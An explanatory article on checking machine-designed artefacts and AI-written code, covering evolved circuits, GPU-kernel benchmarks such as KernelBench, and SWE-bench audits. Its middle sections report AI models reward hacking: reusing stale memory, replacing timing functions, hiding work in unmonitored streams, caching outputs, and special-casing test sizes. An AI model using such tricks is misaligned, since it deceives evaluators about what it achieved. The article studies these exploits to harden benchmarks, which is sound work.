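The bent-wire antenna was safe to use because engineers could measure nearly everything that mattered about it. It had to work at two frequencies and in a limited range of directions. Testing the half of the sky above it in five-degree steps means checking fewer than 1,400 directions at each frequency. A serious fault between those directions is unlikely, because the antenna had to fit into a space about four wavelengths across, and the gain of such a small antenna changes gradually with direction.

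A plain wire is also far less sensitive to its history and surroundings than Layzell's transistors. Its response doesn't depend on the order in which somebody switched things on, and warming a copper wire by 100 degrees lengthens it by less than 0.2 per cent. The surrounding satellite does affect the signal, so measurements on a full-size model are useful. Nobody needed to know why the wire bent where it did, because engineers already knew from the physics of antennas which conditions to test.

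### Wireless chips that people cannot read

Chips for high-frequency wireless signals contain small metal structures that guide, split and combine them. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, designers typically choose a standard arrangement of elements, then adjust its dimensions by slow trial and error or from experience. This keeps the design understandable but leaves most possible shapes unexplored.

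A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University works in the opposite direction, an approach called inverse design. They specify how the structure should behave and let a program find a shape. A neural network speeds up the search by predicting how a candidate layout will behave, which replaces a full electromagnetic simulation. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024) reports that the method produces designs in minutes and could make previously inaccessible designs possible. In a trade-press report, James (2025) names Emir Ali Karahan, a graduate student, as the paper's first author and presents the method as a complement to human creativity.

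Many of the layouts look like random patterns of metal. Sengupta has said people cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional designs. He has also said the program still produces faulty arrangements, which human designers have to correct.

Some faults are to be expected whenever a search relies on fast predictions. Suppose the network's predictions of signal strength have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 decibels, and the search compares 10,000 equally good layouts. The layout with the highest prediction will on average appear about 1.9 decibels better than it is, because the search selects the layout that the network overestimates most. A network that is accurate on typical layouts can therefore be very inaccurate on the one selected. Real errors are not independent, but a search will still favour layouts whose performance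 the network overestimates.

Engineers can catch such errors by running a full simulation of the winning layout, then building the chip and measuring it across its frequency range. For the metal structures alone, this is much like testing the ST5 antenna. A complete amplifier is harder to test because it also contains transistors, which respond differently to weak and strong signals and behave differently as the temperature changes. The number of combinations of conditions to measure grows quickly, and an unfamiliar layout makes it harder to guess which will cause trouble.

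Manufacturing is another source of error, since no factory reproduces a layout exactly. In May 2026, the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering described inverse-designed devices for high-frequency signals in *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*. The college says the devices maintain strong performance despite small manufacturing variations. If measurements on many printed copies confirm this, the devices would avoid one of the weaknesses of Thompson's circuit. Those measurements would not show how the devices respond to larger defects or to changes unrelated to manufacturing.

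### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

Some designs are too expensive to build just to see whether they work. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the merger of two black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by splitting a laser beam, sending it along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms, and comparing the light that returns. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by far less than the width of a proton.

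In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) searched for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. They used a simulator to estimate how clearly each arrangement would register a wave above the noise, within limits meant to be experimentally realistic. They calculate that the best designs could increase the volume of the universe in which a detector can observe events by up to 50 times. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, this means seeing about 3.7 times as far. The gain depends on the kind of event a design is meant to detect.

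The researchers published 50 designs. They have worked out the physical ideas behind some of them, but others remain unexplained. An explanation matters more here than it did for the antenna, because physicists can't put a four-kilometre detector in a test chamber. If they can identify the few components responsible for an improvement, they may be able to test those in a small laboratory experiment, but such an experiment may not reproduce an improvement that depends on the whole arrangement.

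A second simulator, written independently, could catch programming errors in the first, but not a noise source that both sets of programmers had left out. A simulation of a detector in steady operation also doesn't show that engineers could bring all its mirrors into position and hold them there. Nobody has built these instruments, so the claimed gains are still predictions, though they are good reasons to study the designs further.

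### Choosing which conditions to test

Thompson proposed making evolved circuits more reliable by scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once. The chips would come from different batches, sit at different temperatures and run on different supply voltages. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would score badly on the others. The search would take no longer, since the chips would work in parallel.

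He was hopeful but not certain that this would work, because the tests could not include every combination of conditions. Ten chips, ten temperatures and five voltages make 500 combinations, and each round of testing would cover ten. Engineers can also search deliberately for the worst combination. But both approaches cover only the conditions someone has thought to include, and Layzell would have had no reason to include a soldering iron.

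Conventional design limits which conditions can affect a circuit's behavior. Engineers divide a circuit into parts that they can understand separately, and restrict how the parts affect one another. In most digital chips, a clock makes each part wait until the others have settled, so small differences in speed between two copies of a chip don't change the result. Thompson had removed these restrictions to see what the search would do without them. The resulting circuit was remarkably small, but engineers could no longer tell from its structure which changes in its environment would matter. Bird and Layzell accept that constraints make evolved circuits easier to understand but rule out some unconventional designs.

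A partial explanation can answer a question that testing cannot. Each test of Thompson's circuit lasted five seconds, so the search could not have revealed a fault that appeared only after months of normal operation. Investigators later found that whenever the input goes high, the circuit's logic returns to the same fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, so an error is very unlikely to build up from one cycle to the next. They could establish this without knowing how the circuit measured time, but the finding did not show how the circuit would behave on another chip.

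## GPU programs that were fast only in the test

A software test can interfere with what it measures, as Layzell's oscilloscope did, because the program being tested often shares a computer and memory with the test code. Many well-documented examples come from attempts to use AI systems to write faster programs for graphics processors.

### How a benchmark scores a GPU kernel

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of calculations at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one step of a larger calculation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Neural networks consist mostly of such steps, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and run. Most researchers use PyTorch, a programming library with ready-made kernels for common steps. Specialists can often write a faster kernel for a particular case in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming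 its GPUs, but few people have the skill.

KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, gives language models 250 tasks of this kind. A hundred involve a single operation, a hundred a short chain of operations, and fifty a whole neural network. Each task includes a PyTorch program as its specification, and the model has to write a kernel that produces the same results faster.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe how the scoring works. The test compiles the kernel, then runs it and the PyTorch program on the same random inputs. It accepts the kernel if every number y in its output satisfies

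|y − r| ≤ a + b · |r|.

Here r is the corresponding number from PyTorch, a is the absolute tolerance and b is the relative tolerance. The test then runs the kernel three times to warm up the GPU and averages the time of ten more runs. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time, so a value below 1 means the kernel is slower than PyTorch.

The test needs some tolerance because computers round after each addition, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a correct kernel can differ from PyTorch by up to about 0.0006 after several large sums. They set both tolerances to 0.001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers.

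### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system that translates PyTorch programs into CUDA and then speeds them up by evolutionary search. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that in each round several language models proposed new kernels after seeing up to five earlier ones, sorted from slowest to fastest. The system checked the new kernels' output against PyTorch's. On 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks it produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks. For a few operations the reported speedup was 50× or more. The company released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified. One trade-press report was headlined *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

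Outside users soon ran the code, and one found that it made things three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*, which reposts a news report from that week. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Sakana's original code had a subtle mistake. On 22 February Sakana published a statement, preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), that thanked the user @main_horse for testing its kernels. The company said its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

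The exploit relied on memory that still held the correct answer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which introduces an updated benchmark, lists this among the common ways to cheat. The test runs the PyTorch program, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory. PyTorch keeps unused blocks for reuse, so when the new kernel requests space for an output of the same size, it may receive a block that still contains the correct numbers. A kernel that does nothing then passes the check in almost no time. A kernel that fills in only part of its output can pass too, so the problem can begin as an ordinary bug. A search that keeps the fastest accepted kernels will favour those that do the least work.

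Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results suggested the true gain was closer to 10 to 100 per cent, according to the summary in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A gain of that size is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, which is consistent with the original median but far below the claims that drew attention. Sakana later revised the paper as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduces a benchmark with more varied test conditions and uses language models to screen out incorrect kernels. The abstract still reports kernels that outperform PyTorch in practical applications, but it no longer gives a headline speedup.

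### Other ways for a wrong or slow kernel to pass

NVIDIA researchers found many more gaps when they built *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 tasks from recent AI models. They had AI agents write kernels for these tasks and catalogued how some of them defeated the test.

Some kernels hid work from the timer. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. If a kernel puts its calculation in a stream that the timer does not monitor, the timer can stop before the calculation finishes. Some agents changed the timer itself. The test runs in Python, which lets a program replace functions while it is running, so a submission can replace the timing function with one that reports shorter times.

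Other kernels reused their own answers. The test times the same calculation repeatedly, so a kernel can store its output during the correctness check and return it during the timed runs. In a variation, the kernel returns a placeholder and does the calculation only after timing ends, when the test compares the result with the reference.

A kernel can also run faster by calculating with 16-bit numbers and converting the result back to 32 bits. Whether this is cheating depends on how much accuracy the user needs. Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance.

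Finally, a kernel can exploit the narrow range of test inputs. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that returned an input table unchanged if it measured exactly 4,096 by 393,216, the size used in the test, and calculated ReLU properly for any other size. The reported speedup was 374-fold. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate, and the model's instructions did include the code that generates the test inputs, which specified both the table's size and the range of its numbers.

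Testing on a narrow range of inputs can also miss unintentional mistakes. Another GPT-5.5 kernel calculated the variance of a set of numbers by subtracting the square of their mean from the mean of their squares. The formula is mathematically correct, but when those two quantities are large and nearly equal, rounding errors can be larger than the difference between them. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the test inputs but rose to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

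### When the tolerance is larger than the answer

Softmax is the operation that a neural network typically uses to turn a list of scores into probabilities. With n scores, the probability for score xᵢ is

e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ).

The probabilities add up to 1, so with 16,384 classes they average 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. If a faulty kernel writes zero for every class, each number is wrong by about 0.00006. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 allows errors more than ten times as large, so the kernel passes without calculating anything.

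Reducing the tolerance to 0.0001 may not stop an output of zeros from passing. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average of e^x is about 1.72, so the largest possible probability is about 2.72 / (16,384 × 1.72), or 0.000097, which is still below the tolerance.

Lin and colleagues reject an output that is all zeros unless the reference output is trivial too. That rule would catch this kernel, but not one that wrote 1/16,384 for every class. A relative tolerance would catch both, since the zeros are wrong by 100 per cent and the constant by up to 72 per cent. But a relative tolerance alone fails correct kernels when the true answer is close to zero, because ordinary rounding error can then be larger than the answer. The test therefore still needs an absolute tolerance, which has to suit the size of the numbers in each task.

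Lin and colleagues set the tolerance for most tasks by running the PyTorch program repeatedly on random inputs and adding 25 per cent to the absolute tolerance it needed. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) objects to copying a tolerance from the measured error of an existing program, because any less accurate program then fails whether or not the difference matters. He would derive the tolerance from the number format, the operation's sensitivity to small errors and the accuracy the application needs, though people rarely write these down. In his example, four kernels that all use 8-bit numbers can differ by about 1 per cent, and a test requiring agreement to 0.00001 would fail three of them.

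Strict tolerances cause false rejections. When Zhang and colleagues tightened their tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 per cent. Its average speedup over PyTorch on the solved tasks rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the tasks it now failed were mainly ones with large sums, where its kernels tended to be slow. Anyone who looked only at the new average would have concluded that the model's kernels were faster than PyTorch's.

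### How common the problem has been

Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions for reward hacking, or 14.5 per cent of the total.

| Type of exploit | How it works | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculates with shorter numbers and converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timer | Replaces functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden stream | Runs the calculation where the timer does not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
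| Stored answer | Saves the output and returns it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | Includes work hidden in other threads and kernels that calculate correctly only once | 29 | 0.7% |

The largest category is also the most debatable, since some users would accept a less precise answer. Without it, the share is about 8 per cent. The figure includes only what the checks caught. It also comes from a search in which later agents could build on solutions the test had already accepted, so it isn't the chance that a single independent attempt will cheat.

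A test can also overstate a correct kernel's speedup by comparing it with an artificially slow program. KernelBench timed PyTorch in its default 32-bit mode. On recent NVIDIA chips, one line of code switches PyTorch to a faster mode called TF32, which rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications and sends them through specialised circuits. A submitted kernel could turn on this mode, call NVIDIA's standard library and appear far faster than PyTorch.

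Zhang and colleagues re-measured seven models in May 2026, with TF32 switched on for PyTorch and with additional hidden tests. GPT-5.5 did best, but its geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels typically took about 14 per cent longer than PyTorch's. None of the other models averaged above 1 either.

The fairer baseline accounted for most of the drop. On chains of operations, it reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then reduced it to 0.85. On single operations, where shortcuts are easier, the hidden tests alone reduced the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

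Many of the gains were real, and GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53 per cent of the tasks. Its kernel for GELU, another simple operation, combined seven steps into one, ran 8.5 times as fast and gave correct results on every hidden test. GPT-5.5's kernels also averaged a speedup of 1.63 on chains of operations in a 16-bit format for which PyTorch already uses the specialised circuits.

Some tasks were themselves defective. In three, the correct answer was always zero. One of these capped every number at zero and then raised every negative number to zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros directly and recorded speedups of 34 to 235 times. Its output was correct for every possible input, so no correctness test could have rejected it. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier filtered out 43 tasks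 for reasons including outputs that were close to zero or hardly varied with the input. In its update, the lab repaired most of the defective tasks and replaced the rest.

### Varied and hidden inputs

Work on GPU kernels has since measured how much some of the precautions that Cheng and colleagues recommend achieve, including more varied test sets.

Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on four versions of the test inputs: the original numbers, the same numbers multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. A kernel that failed on any version counted as wrong. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the original test and failed a hidden one. Reversing the signs exposed the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut.

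They varied the numbers but kept the tables the same size, because tailoring a kernel to one size is a legitimate way to make it faster. Changing the size would not have exposed the ReLU shortcut anyway, since the kernel calculated correctly for every other size.

These tests still miss some wrong kernels. With 16,384 classes, the correct softmax probabilities would not exceed about 0.0002 in any of the four versions, so the kernel that writes only zeros would pass all four at a tolerance of 0.001.

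A kernel by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed for a different reason. The task was to average a measure of prediction error over a table of 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns. Each column had its own label, but the kernel applied the labels to the rows. Because the test numbers were random and unrelated to the labels, the average over a billion entries was almost the same as the correct one. The kernel passed all four versions with a speedup of 8.3. Predictions that were high in columns with one label and low in columns with the other would have exposed the mistake, but no amount of random data of the original kind would have.

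Hidden tests also become less useful once a model can learn about them. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no feedback between attempts. They warn that a model told which version it failed could adjust its kernel to pass that version without fixing the underlying fault. Their four versions are fixed and public, so developers could also anticipate them. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has added an optional tool that draws numbers from several distributions, including some that occasionally produce very large values, but the benchmark still uses a single standard distribution by default.

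### Physical speed limits

No kernel can calculate faster than the chip's circuits or move data faster than its memory allows. The shortest possible time for a task is therefore

max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the shortest possible time for multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations, which need at least 0.138 milliseconds at 990 trillion operations a second. Reading both tables and writing the result takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the larger figure is the limit, and a measured time below 0.138 milliseconds is a sign that something is wrong.

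The same method would have exposed the ReLU shortcut without any hidden test. The table holds 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, and a real ReLU kernel has to read and write all of them, about 12.9 billion bytes in total. The H200 chip that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so the task takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that did all this work could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second, but Stanford timed PyTorch's ReLU at about 7 milliseconds on the slower H100.

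A large speedup is not suspicious in itself, because some PyTorch programs are very slow to begin with. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup and its distance from the physical limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the limit. If that kernel were faulty, it would pass the plausibility check, which flags only times below the limit for investigation. Lin and colleagues do not report how many of their 589 cases this check caught.

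The limit can also make a sound solution look suspect, because Lin and colleagues calculate it from the size of the tables and ignore the values. A kernel that legitimately skips work when a pattern in the data allows it may appear impossibly fast. An extreme case is a kernel that returns zeros for a task whose answer is always zero. A time below the limit is a good reason for a person to read the code, but it doesn't prove cheating.

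Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, and found that 28 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did. Even if such a kernel is faster, it may be useless to someone whose model already fills the GPU's memory.

### Code review by a second model

Reading the code can reveal a shortcut that gives the right answer on every test. Lin and colleagues had a language model inspect each submission before it ran, and they also ran automatic checks for hidden streams and altered timers. Some submissions got around this by including compiled machine code disguised as text, which a code reviewer cannot easily read. The researchers also require a person to review any kernel they adopt as a new baseline.

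Zhang and colleagues measured how many exploits review catches after the other corrections. They had two models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, review each of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the hidden tests. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers judged that two of these were legitimate and four were real exploits, or 0.9 per cent of the 453.

The true percentage of wrong kernels is probably higher. Only Claude flagged another eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect algebraic simplifications that stayed within the tolerance. A user would want to reject those too, even if none was an attempt to cheat. Neither reviewer flagged the remaining 405 kernels, but the two may well miss some of the same errors, as Iyengar's panel of nine model judges apparently did.

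GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34 kernels. Most of these disputes were about exceptional cases, such as what a kernel should return when its input contains NaN, a special value that marks an undefined result. In these cases, the PyTorch program and the kernel behave differently, and nobody has stated whether the difference matters. Veit wants developers to fill these gaps in the specification. He also proposes that anyone who writes a test show that it rejects at least one known bad kernel that passes the basic checks.

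Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. One of the four supposed exploits calculates a running product along each row of a table. It stops when the product reaches zero and leaves the rest of the row as zeros. Both models classed this as a hack, and the researchers accepted their verdict. Claude said the kernel would give wrong answers for numbers that do not shrink the product to zero. But the published code stops only once the product is exactly zero, and for ordinary finite numbers a product that has reached zero stays there. GPT-5.5 noted that the result differs only if an infinity or a NaN comes later in the row. The kernel's speedup of 4.3 does depend on the test numbers, because numbers between 0 and 1 bring the product to zero after about 150 multiplications, but its output is correct for almost any practical purpose.

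Zhang and colleagues asked the models to replace the four kernels with new ones, written without seeing the test inputs or table sizes. None of the four exploits worked after that. But hiding the inputs and sizes also withholds information that the researchers say elsewhere is essential for writing fast kernels.

### Alternating attack and repair

Attacking the benchmark itself is the approach closest to Cheng and colleagues' advice on adversarial testing. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated this with three AI agents in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. The hacker tries to earn a high score without doing the task. The fixer changes the test to block the exploit. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats with the repaired test.

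In the loop, the hacker could read the test's source code, which let it find attacks that the researchers' outside attackers never found. One hacker searched the computer's memory for the PyTorch program used as the baseline and altered it to do pointless work before each measurement. The reported speedup was 93,862x. No attacker found this method in 49 attempts on the same task without the source code.

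Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, using a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then carried out 133 attacks based on 15 published exploits. Its success rate was 62 per cent against the original test and zero against the repaired one. When models devised their own attacks, the success rate fell from 76 per cent to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61 per cent to zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

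With no successes in 133 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3 per cent on the success rate, but the true bound is looser because the attempts were variations on only 15 ideas. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it produced a speedup of at least 12. They chose this threshold to exclude some arguably legitimate kernels that used TF32, but honest speedups are usually below 2, so a false speedup of 5 would be seriously misleading and still not count as a success. They tested only one task, matrix multiplication. All 100 tasks share the same testing code, so a repaired timer protects all of them. But returning the input unchanged, as in the ReLU shortcut, does not work for matrix multiplication, so the evaluation provides little evidence about exploits that depend on the operation.

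The final version of the repaired test also rejected every honest kernel, because the fixer had blocked the standard method of loading custom CUDA code along with the exploits. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which still passed because it never used that method. After they had the fixer relax the test, it accepted 98 per cent of Gemini's honest kernels and 92 per cent of Claude's, and still blocked all the attacks they counted.

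A low attack success rate can be misleading if the test also rejects honest work. After five rounds, an intermediate version of the test let through only 5 per cent of Gemini's attacks based on published exploits and none of the attacks it devised itself, but it also rejected every honest kernel. Once the researchers relaxed that version enough to accept honest work, 41 per cent of the attacks based on published exploits and 61 per cent of Gemini's own succeeded. Even after 14 rounds, the hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits.

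The method was less effective on Terminal Bench, a collection of varied tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 50 to 39 per cent for published exploits and from 39 to 17 per cent for the stronger model's own attacks. Some tasks had flaws that no change to the test could fix. One required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the test could check only that the file was gone.

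Repairing the tests also reduced the share of honest solutions they accepted, from 76 to 65 per cent. In one task, the agent had to debug a program that fits a statistical model to data. The fixer added a check that compared the program's intermediate calculations with those of a reference solution. The check stopped agents from simply declaring that the program worked, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the fitting method, for instance by adding a standard penalty for overly complex models.

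## Coding benchmarks that reject correct fixes and accept wrong ones

A GPU kernel has to produce the same numbers as an existing PyTorch program, so its specification is nearly complete. But a bug report usually describes one symptom, with little detail about how the rest of the program should behave. Developers can often fix the symptom in several ways, some of which break something else. A benchmark that scores bug fixes automatically has to separate the correct fixes from the wrong ones, and the best-known benchmarks have often rejected correct fixes and accepted wrong ones.

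### How SWE-bench scores a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request filed on the code-sharing site GitHub, that the project's developers later resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to show that the patch has not broken working code. The patch succeeds only if every test passes.

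The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, whose details they knew, and had no reason to make the tests accept a different one. The tests can therefore be unreliable for unfamiliar patches, even though the model never sees them.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that the screening discarded 68.3 per cent in total. OpenAI drew 500 tasks from the remainder and called them SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used this set for more than a year to report their models' progress.

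### Correct fixes that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that were not in the description. The remaining seven had other problems.

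One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user had complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file starts by importing that function. If a patch does the same job with a function of a different name, the import fails and the tests stop before checking any diagrams. The task description gives programmers no reason to choose that name.

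In another task, the developers had fixed three faults in one mathematical function at once. The task description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited tasks. Faulty tests make a task harder to pass, so an audit that starts from a model's failures will find more of them than an audit of randomly chosen tasks. The 82 tasks found to have faulty tests are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because the tests for tasks that o3 solved reliably may still reject other correct solutions.

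Tests of this kind also favor memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that version 4.1 of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. A model trained on the developers' fix could pass these tests, but a sound fix written without that knowledge would probably fail. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

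It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and flagged 286 as suspicious. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4 per cent of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks are broken.

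Unlike the earlier estimate, this one uses the full public set as its denominator and counts tests that are too lenient. The denominator includes 445 tasks that the filter had passed and neither review covered. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1 per cent. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an earlier audit in which one person reviewed every task and judged 15 to 24 per cent unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or narrow tests. That figure leaves out lenient tests, so the two audits disagree less than their headline figures do.

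The best models nevertheless passed 80.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro. If 27 to 34 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8 to 14 per cent of the benchmark. Some of these passes are due to lenient tests, and others may be due to models remembering the original fix. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that agents had also often read the reference solution in the project's stored version history.

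### Wrong fixes that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three AI tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark scores a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed in the original fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the project's test files, 7.8 per cent of the passing patches failed. That alone lowered the tools' success rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

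To find errors that none of the developers' tests would catch, a program called PatchDiff compares an AI-written patch with the developers' own. It records which functions run during the existing tests to find those that use the changed code. It then shows a language model both patches and asks for a new test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6 per cent of the passing patches.

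One of these patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy checks the coordinates of each new point and rejects imaginary ones. A user reported that it also rejected the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was switched off. The developers corrected the check so that it recognised real numbers in that mode. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the reported error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also let SymPy accept imaginary coordinates in that mode. PatchDiff exposed the mistake with a test that tried to create a point with imaginary coordinates.

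A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6 per cent) to be certainly wrong. Extrapolating from this sample and adding the patches that failed the full test suite, they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by just over six percentage points.

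METR applied a stricter standard by asking whether a project would adopt the code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that maintainers can merge into a project's main version.) LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the rejected share ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

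Maintainers sometimes reject good patches, so METR included human-written ones to measure how strict the maintainers were. After it adjusted for this, roughly half of the passing AI patches still fell short. But daily.dev's summary under the same title lists poor code quality among the reasons for rejection, alongside damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. A patch that works but is badly written is a false acceptance only if the specification requires maintainable code. Rejections for poor code quality may explain much of the gap between METR's figure and the 11 per cent that Wang and colleagues estimated. METR also notes that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their work after criticism as a human contributor would.

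### Changes that nobody requested

An agent can complete its task and still cause unwanted side effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether two benchmarks detect them. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena sets office tasks in a web browser. Both check the stored data after the agent finishes. Abrich took correct runs, edited each in one specific way, and ran the benchmark's own verifier on the result.

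In one AppWorld task, the agent must request payment from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so that one coworker received two, and the run still passed. The tests match each new request to an expected share by its recipient, so they treat the duplicate as the same entry, and no test checks the number of requests.

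Abrich repeated the final action in 48 tasks, and 39 of the edited runs passed. The repetition added no records in 33 of those, so there was no evidence of harm, but it created duplicates in the other six. AppWorld rejected all 168 runs in which he had left out work or entered a wrong value. He chose his edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these numbers don't measure how common such gaps are. But agents do repeat actions in practice, and in 29 failed attempts from AppWorld's own baseline runs, they sent the same payment request twice.

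To guard against unrequested changes, WorkArena had a small program inside the web page that raised a flag when somebody altered a field that was not part of the task. But submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the flag. When the verifier ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Running it after every entry caught many of these changes, but not an extra text field that the agent filled in last.

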